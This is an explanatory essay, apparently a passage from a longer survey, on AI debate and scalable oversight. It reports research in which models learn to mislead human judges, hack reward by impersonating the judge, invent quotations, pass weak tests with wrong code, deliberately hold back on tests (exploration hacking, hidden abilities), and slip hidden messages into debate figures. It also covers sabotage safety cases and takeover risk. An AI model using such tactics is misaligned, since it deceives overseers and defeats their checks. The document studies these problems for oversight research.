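The models could often detect the conflict when Xu asked them, in a new session, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of the models gave usable results. They answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, but for less than 12% of those on which they had rightly picked one. Xu didn't test people on the same claims and relied on the dataset's labels, so we don't know whether people would do better. A debate usually gives the judge evidence for both sides, so this tendency to pick a side wrongly could affect many verdicts. An AI judge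 might read both the favorable load test and the engineer's remark about cold weather and still declare the bridge safe.

### What a critic adds before any training

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues covered nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged, three of them weaker than Gemini. In three sets, Gemini could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything Gemini saw.

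Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers, both with and without an information gap. When the text was hidden, all the judges except the weakest also did better after a debate than with no help, but they would have done better still by reading the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, the two middling judges gained little or nothing from debate. The weakest judge did worse with it, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Much of debate's success with hidden texts may have come from showing judges passages they couldn't otherwise read.

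Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the AI chose its own answer, which was right 71% to 88% of the time depending on the type of question. In consultancy, judges usually accepted the AI's choice, whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic is useful. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed, and neither had to defend a position it thought was false. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes right and wrong solutions, however common each is.

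Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The other two critics were only about as good at this as their judges, which also tended to stop checking once a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

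Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals changed few verdicts. Elasky and colleagues say the explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated post by the same researchers, adds a mathematics test and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

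### Learning to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without a critic. They trained a small model to choose between two answers to questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its choice. Its reward came from a second model that predicted human judgments. The second model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories in one version, and from general preferences between chatbot replies in the other.

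Wen and colleagues trained another small model to write programs. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program.

People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could look at the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

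| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks themselves. After the models were trained with the first kind of reward, people misjudged 58.5% of their answers about the stories, which is worse than random guessing.

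Nobody had told the models to mislead. The story model learned to support wrong answers with selected quotations and with invented statistics that sounded more plausible than its earlier inventions. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a student thought of. Its code also became harder to read, so students relied even more on those tests. In one case, its program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the student's tests.

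When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The choice of reward therefore caused the problem. The models were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are dated, but better models would have more ways to look right when they are wrong.

### Training the checker as well

Developers could also train the checker, or verifier, so that it learns to catch the tricks as they appear. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a way to do this. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics, with models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

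One model plays two kinds of prover. The helpful prover earns a reward when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution, and the sneaky prover earns one when it does so with a wrong solution. The researchers then train a fresh verifier on right and wrong solutions from all earlier rounds, and train the provers against it. The sneaky prover resembles Morgana, the hostile selector in the image experiments. The verifier judges one solution at a time and never sees the provers argue with each other.

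Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might translate a single phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues could test only a few kinds of attack, all by models like the prover, so the verifier's improvement doesn't establish soundness, which would require it to reject wrong solutions whatever the prover does.

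Kirchner and colleagues also tested the solutions on people, who had 45 seconds for each one. A prover trained only to get right answers solved the most problems, but people became slower and less accurate at checking its work. This prover began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and were right far more often. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

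People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds up, a small AI could usefully stand in for a person as the judge, since solutions that are hard for the AI to check would also be hard for people. Tricks learned against a small AI judge would also work on people.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to unstable training and weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

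Kirchner and colleagues got a much better result with hurried people than Wen and colleagues did, but Kirchner's team used the true answers to train the verifier and to reward each prover for playing its role. A company training a model to write engineering assessments wouldn't have the true answers.

### Training a generator and a critic together

Debate training rewards AIs based only on the judge's verdict, so it is meant to work on tasks without known answers. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success, but its debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

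Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, let the AI choose its own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition. Each debate had four steps:

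1. The generator, Alice, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, Bob, reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

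These two rewards always add up to 1, so Bob can gain only what Alice loses. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles and learns from both rewards. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

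For comparison, they trained the same model to play Alice without Bob. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. About 90% of its solutions contained remarks in which it pretended to be the judge or the absent critic by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all of them did by 60%. The judge checked less and less carefully, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

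With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for Alice alone. A model rewarded with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain is small, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher is too high, because the calculation assumes that repeated attempts at the same problem are independent. A bigger practical advantage of debate is that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who lack the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so if they trained Alice alone, they wouldn't know when to stop.

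The researchers repeated the experiment with a weakened judge that couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Its verdicts were least reliable with Alice alone, more reliable with a critique from Bob, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to him. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing without training, but most of their judges' benefit came from critics who knew more. A judge that can check very little itself also has more to gain from a rebuttal.

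In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as before. This is a mild test, because a model can abandon an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in earlier training.

Two simpler remedies didn't work. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the model learned to hack the judge faster. Making Alice write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, lowered her peak accuracy and didn't prevent hacking.

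### Why critics needed word limits

In early runs with no length limit on Bob's critiques, the critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge favored long critiques, as some of the human judges favored longer arguments. Bob also had the advantage of writing last, so he could tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she had to prepare for any attack he might make.

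Kenton and colleagues therefore told Bob to write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward if he wrote more. He could still reason in private at any length. All three limits kept the game balanced, but at 150 words he wrote more aggressively and sometimes won too easily. A drawback of the limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

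Even with the limits, Bob didn't become an honest critic. In most runs, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because attacking earned him more reward. Some of his critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others complained about ambiguous wording in the problem or claimed catastrophic flaws in bold type and capital letters. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

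Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this mostly acceptable because developers would discard Bob after training, as in the 2018 proposal. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit Bob's tricks don't inspire confidence. The town official would have more reason to worry, because someone who uses a debate to decide about one claim has to read what Bob writes.

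Another team trained a generator and a critic on mathematics at about the same time, with a Qwen model in both roles and a smaller Llama model as judge. The generator's accuracy improved more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

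Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other team's problems were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of them, and they think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own experiment used stronger models and harder problems, and trained all the model's parameters. The word limits probably mattered too. The other critic could write several hundred words, and Bob also took over the game when nothing limited him. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time to see which matters most.

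It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions to each of 28 programming, mathematics and logic problems and selecting the ones that a judge rated highest. On the programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain.

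In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because real training can teach a generator tricks that work on every problem and selection can't. A critic may have to keep learning to expose such tricks. Arcadia Alignment's experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

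### Is the judge's accuracy the right measure?

The other team's generator improved even though the judge was rejecting more and more right solutions. This can happen because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that get more reward than the others. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, its verdicts are correct only 28% of the time, but a right solution still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A judge that accepted everything would be correct 80% of the time, but the generator would learn nothing because every solution would get the same reward.

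Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make a similar objection to most debate experiments in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Their example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge always believes the answer the AI picks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems.

They propose measuring how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the right one, and *p*₂ the same probability when it argues for a wrong one. The *agent score difference* is

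log *p*₁ − log *p*₂.

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. For OpenTrust it is zero, because the judge believes both completely. The measure doesn't depend on how often the AI tells the truth, so researchers don't have to assume that a future AI will be as honest as current ones.

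Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and several alternatives on 100 grade-school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the advisers. They used a version of the measure in which 2 is a perfect score and 0 means that lying works as well as telling the truth. Debate scored about 1.4. A judge that ignored the advisers scored 1.24, and one that read a single argument scored 1.23. A judge that could question a consultant scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

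They conclude that conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But consultants were also told that neither their answer nor their arguments had to be correct, while the advisers who wrote a single argument weren't told that their arguments could be incorrect. Consultants may therefore have been more willing to make false arguments, which could partly explain the low scores.

A rough version of the measure also works for people who only accept or reject an answer. It subtracts the share of wrong answers they accept from the share of right answers they accept. The table applies it to some of the experiments with human judges described earlier.

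| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human consultant | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Hidden stories, human debaters | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 as consultant | 74% | 13% | 61 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 as debaters | 78% | 22% | 56 |
| COVID-19 claims, consultant | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| COVID-19 claims, debaters | 70% | 30% | 40 |
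| Threatened animals, full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| Threatened animals, AI's justification | 98% | 60% | 38 |

Debate does better than consultancy on this measure, except with GPT-4, which was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Ranking the methods by accuracy can give a different order. Judges would be more accurate with the AI's justifications than with the full article if the AI were usually right, but the justifications would leave the AI with much less to lose by giving a wrong answer.

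Someone choosing a protocol for training could start with this measure, but it describes an AI that hasn't yet been trained against the judge. In the single-player training run by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdicts were fairly accurate at first but got steadily worse as Alice learned to exploit the judge. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the measurement throughout training. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the worst scores, because an average can hide a few questions on which the AI gains by lying.

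## Would a sound protocol show that an AI is honest?

If debates always led the official to the right verdict about the bridge, they would settle whether trucks can cross, but they would not show that the AI is honest or safe. A developer who trains an AI on such verdicts usually wants the training to make it honest, so that its answers stay correct when nobody checks them, and wants an honest AI to be safe to use. But the AI could learn to answer correctly only when it expects a check. And even an AI that is right 99% of the time could cause a disaster if it wrongly says that a bridge can carry trucks.

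### From good verdicts to a safe AI

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the extra premises a developer would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, mostly written at UK AISI, concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside the AI company that built it. One copy discusses ideas with the developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for about 12 hours on a question that would take a person one to two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results.

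Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Correctness is easier to reason about than an AI's intentions, but it isn't what people usually mean by honesty. Under this definition, an AI that makes an innocent mistake is dishonest, while an honest AI can still mislead people with true statements.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What the argument still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers win the debate game | Theorems about idealized debaters | The questions that matter have stable arguments |
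| The judge's answers are reliable | Experiments on questions with known answers | Systematic errors are also small on questions nobody can check |
| Training finds the winning strategies | Modest gains from debate training in mathematics | The AI doesn't hold back |
| The AI stays honest in deployment | An argument for continued training, but no test | Retraining is frequent enough |
| The setting tolerates single errors | A proposed setup with limited access to the outside world | Sabotage takes many bad actions |

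The argument needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be about 33%. If a premise failed, the argument couldn't show that the AI was safe, though the AI might still be safe. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining this argument with independent ones, such as those based on tests of the AI's behavior or studies of its internal workings.

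### Does the game reward correct answers?

Buhl and colleagues have no answer key, so they use an imaginary procedure as the standard for correct answers. The procedure includes every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome at the end of each branch. Running it would take far too much computation, but a debate that follows one branch should give nearly the same answer.

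Most of the theory is about whether checking one branch is enough. Obfuscated arguments were the main obstacle, and prover-estimator debate avoids them if the arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to show that real research questions meet this condition, so they left the box for that evidence empty. In their account, the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but not useful.

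The full procedure could also give wrong answers. An experienced researcher may be able to tell that a plan will fail without being able to explain why, and then no tree of arguments would show it. A false claim could also survive by using an ambiguous term, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose that trick but prover-estimator debate can't, and Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two.

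The judge must also make few systematic errors. Trials in mathematics can measure how often people are wrong, though the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. The AI that imitates people's verdicts during training might misrepresent them on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the AI it judges. Buhl and colleagues would try to rule this out by showing in tests that the imitator isn't capable of it, but this may not work for very capable imitators. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

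### What if the AI holds back?

Even with a perfect game, training can reinforce only the strategies that the debaters try. In *exploration hacking*, an AI avoids some strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might know the best objection to an argument and never use it. The rewards would then level off, just as they would if the debaters had nothing left to learn.

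A debater normally loses more often if it holds back. But one model often plays both sides, and if it avoided the same kind of argument in both roles, neither side would be at a disadvantage.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the AI isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back, although Bob might be holding back too. Another is to have a trusted model make many attempts at each problem and keep the best, to estimate roughly how much the AI in training should have been able to discover. Nobody knows how to get a reliable guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

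The debate training on competition mathematics doesn't fill that gap, because a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the AI avoided strategies that would have worked better.

### Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake

Economists have used mechanism design, the theory of how to set rules and rewards for people who have private information and aims of their own, to study a similar problem. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the theory to AIs whose aims and abilities are both unknown. A capable AI can pretend to be a weaker one by failing a test on purpose, but a weak AI can't pass a test that is beyond it, and disclosure games have the same asymmetry.

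If a developer tests an AI and then decides how much freedom to give it, the result depends on whether more capable AIs tend to have better or worse aims.

If more capable AIs have better aims, the developer can offer more freedom to any AI that passes a harder test. Capable AIs pass because they want the freedom, and weaker ones can't pass. In the model, the developer does as well as if it had known every AI's aims and abilities from the start.

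If more capable AIs have worse aims, the developer would like to give them less freedom. But a capable AI can then deliberately fail the capability test and receive the freedom meant for weaker ones. Any rule that tries to treat the two differently gives the capable AI a reason to hide its ability. The test is therefore useless, because the developer can do no better than offer every AI the same set of permitted actions.

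An AI can pass a test only if it has the ability being tested, but it can fail on purpose, so failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability. An AI that aims to be trusted has a reason to reveal its abilities only if doing so advances its goals. This is a problem for developers who plan to restrict the most capable models, because the plan gives those models a reason to fail. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies the same assumption, that an AI can hide abilities but not fake them, to repeated interactions. It traces the idea to a 1989 model in which people could understate what they owned but not overstate it.

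Bergemann and colleagues are more optimistic about using a weak AI to oversee a strong one. Suppose only the strong AI knows the right weight limit for the bridge, and it wants a limit 3 tons higher. Its loss in points is the square of the distance in tons between the actual limit and the one it wants. An overseer who knows only about the 3-ton bias can add a penalty of 6 points for every ton in the limit. Moving from the AI's favorite limit to the right one then adds 9 points to its loss but lowers its penalty by 18. Going another ton lower would add 7 more points of loss and lower the penalty by only 6, so the AI does best by setting the right limit.

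The overseer might be biased too. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schemes for the overseer to choose from. Even an overseer with an unknown bias would pick a scheme that makes the strong AI do what people want. But the overseer has to know the strong AI's bias, for example from reading its reasoning. If people could reliably learn an AI's aims that way, much of the original problem would already be solved. The result also depends on the simple form of the AI's preferences, and Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified.

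### Keeping errors rare and harmless

An AI that does well in training might behave differently in deployment, because the tasks are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to have the right aims. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training it during deployment. Debaters would argue about every answer and action, and the developers would regularly retrain the AI on the results.

A finished research paper would get a stricter check. A version of the AI trained for checking would debate the paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it survived every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three. But if its errors fell where the judge had a systematic weakness, it might survive every debate, and more debates wouldn't help.

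Some errors would remain, so the last premise is that a few of them can't do serious harm. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions during its 12 hours and 1% of them, or about ten, are bad. If sabotaging the research takes 30 bad actions, the AI is very unlikely to succeed, but if it takes five, ten could be more than enough, since Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible.

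An average error rate of 1% could also mean 99 perfect runs and one in which every action was bad. So the limit has to hold within each run, and Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to enforce it. Resetting the data center makes it harder for the AI to spread a plan over several runs. The researchers don't estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take, and note that the number could fall as training makes the AI more capable.

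The bridge doesn't meet this condition, because one wrong answer could lead to a collapse. Continued training wouldn't help, since it corrects the AI only after the mistake. For such high-stakes decisions, Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas, such as having the AI generate many candidate actions and checking them before it takes any of them.

Overall, they judged in May 2025 that the argument "is not strong with current techniques." Researchers have since improved the debate protocols and trained models with debate, which helps with the first and third premises. Neither advance provides an exploration guarantee or shows that an AI would stay honest in deployment.

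### Honest debaters with another aim

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the AI could use its debates for another purpose even if all five premises held, and it gave correct answers and won with true arguments.

A debater can usually win with any of several true arguments. An honest debater arguing against trucks might be able to point to the load test, rust on the joints, or cracks in a repair by a particular contractor. If it always chose the cracks, the official would reach the right verdict but might also think less of the contractor, and remember that when the town next hired someone. The opponent would have nothing false to attack. In the earlier examples, selected evidence misled the judge about the claim itself, but here the judge is right about the claim and the selection affects some other belief or decision.

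Holland and colleagues show mathematically that an existing protocol, doubly-efficient debate, allows this. The protocol has to tolerate tiny errors in Alice's predictions of human judgments, so she can report slightly high figures if some unrelated fact is true and slightly low ones if it is false. Each figure reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while Alice still wins often enough.

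Bob could also check whether Alice's figures keep leaning the same way over a series of rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but makes more work for the judge, and it doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no other hidden messages.

The problem is worst when people read the debate, but it remains when developers use debate only for training, because an AI that writes research papers can still choose among many correct versions of a paper. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims could miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

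Holland and colleagues show what the rules permit. An AI would use this freedom only if it had some other aim, and a correct verdict can't rule out such an aim.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superintelligence

The safety case assumes that the AI is not extremely superhuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving disagree about whether people could align systems far beyond that level. Yudkowsky has long argued that such systems would probably destroy humanity. Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organization that works on aligning superintelligence.

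Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they first took turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and held a hand higher the more they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signaled strong disagreement.

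Yudkowsky gives more of his reasons in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong goals. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding and methods.

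*The Problem* also argues that AI may pass through the human range quickly. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general ability improved similarly fast, researchers would have little time to test oversight on slightly superhuman systems. If an AI had the wrong goals, its correct answers during training might show only that it understood what its judges wanted.

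Irving is also less optimistic than the raised hand might suggest. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described scalable oversight as a way for models to help supervise themselves, so that supervision keeps up as they become more capable. He expects the leading companies to combine it with training in good character and close monitoring. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will, and he said that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale."

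The theorems about debate assume, among other things, that an honest Alice knows the answer to every question she might face. Irving has in mind an AI with powerful heuristics that it can't fully explain. Such an AI might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, so a false claim could win.

Irving also doubts that good behavior at human level will carry over to superintelligence, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions properly but would write extremely racist poems. Newer models generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

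We may learn little about superintelligence from current debate experiments. Irving says that today's AIs lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, while people can debate for hours and exchange dozens of points. He wants to use mathematical models and small experiments to find problems that will appear only in stronger systems, then show companies which training methods fail and which succeed.

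Irving and Yudkowsky both consider current methods inadequate, and both want governments or companies to act. *The Problem* calls for an aggressive policy response, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now. They disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Irving thinks that theory and experiments on weaker systems can teach researchers enough about superintelligence to improve its training. Yudkowsky thinks that current institutions, or anything close to them, can't solve the problem. Both views are predictions, because nobody has been able to study a superintelligent system.

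Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2018 proposal, is similarly cautious about current methods. According to the summary in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will work out a solution as they improve. People would then have to decide whether to trust safety research written by AIs, the situation Buhl and colleagues had in mind. They think such research could plausibly be low-stakes under careful conditions. But if developers relied on one false paper to decide that the next, much stronger AI was safe, that single error could do great harm.
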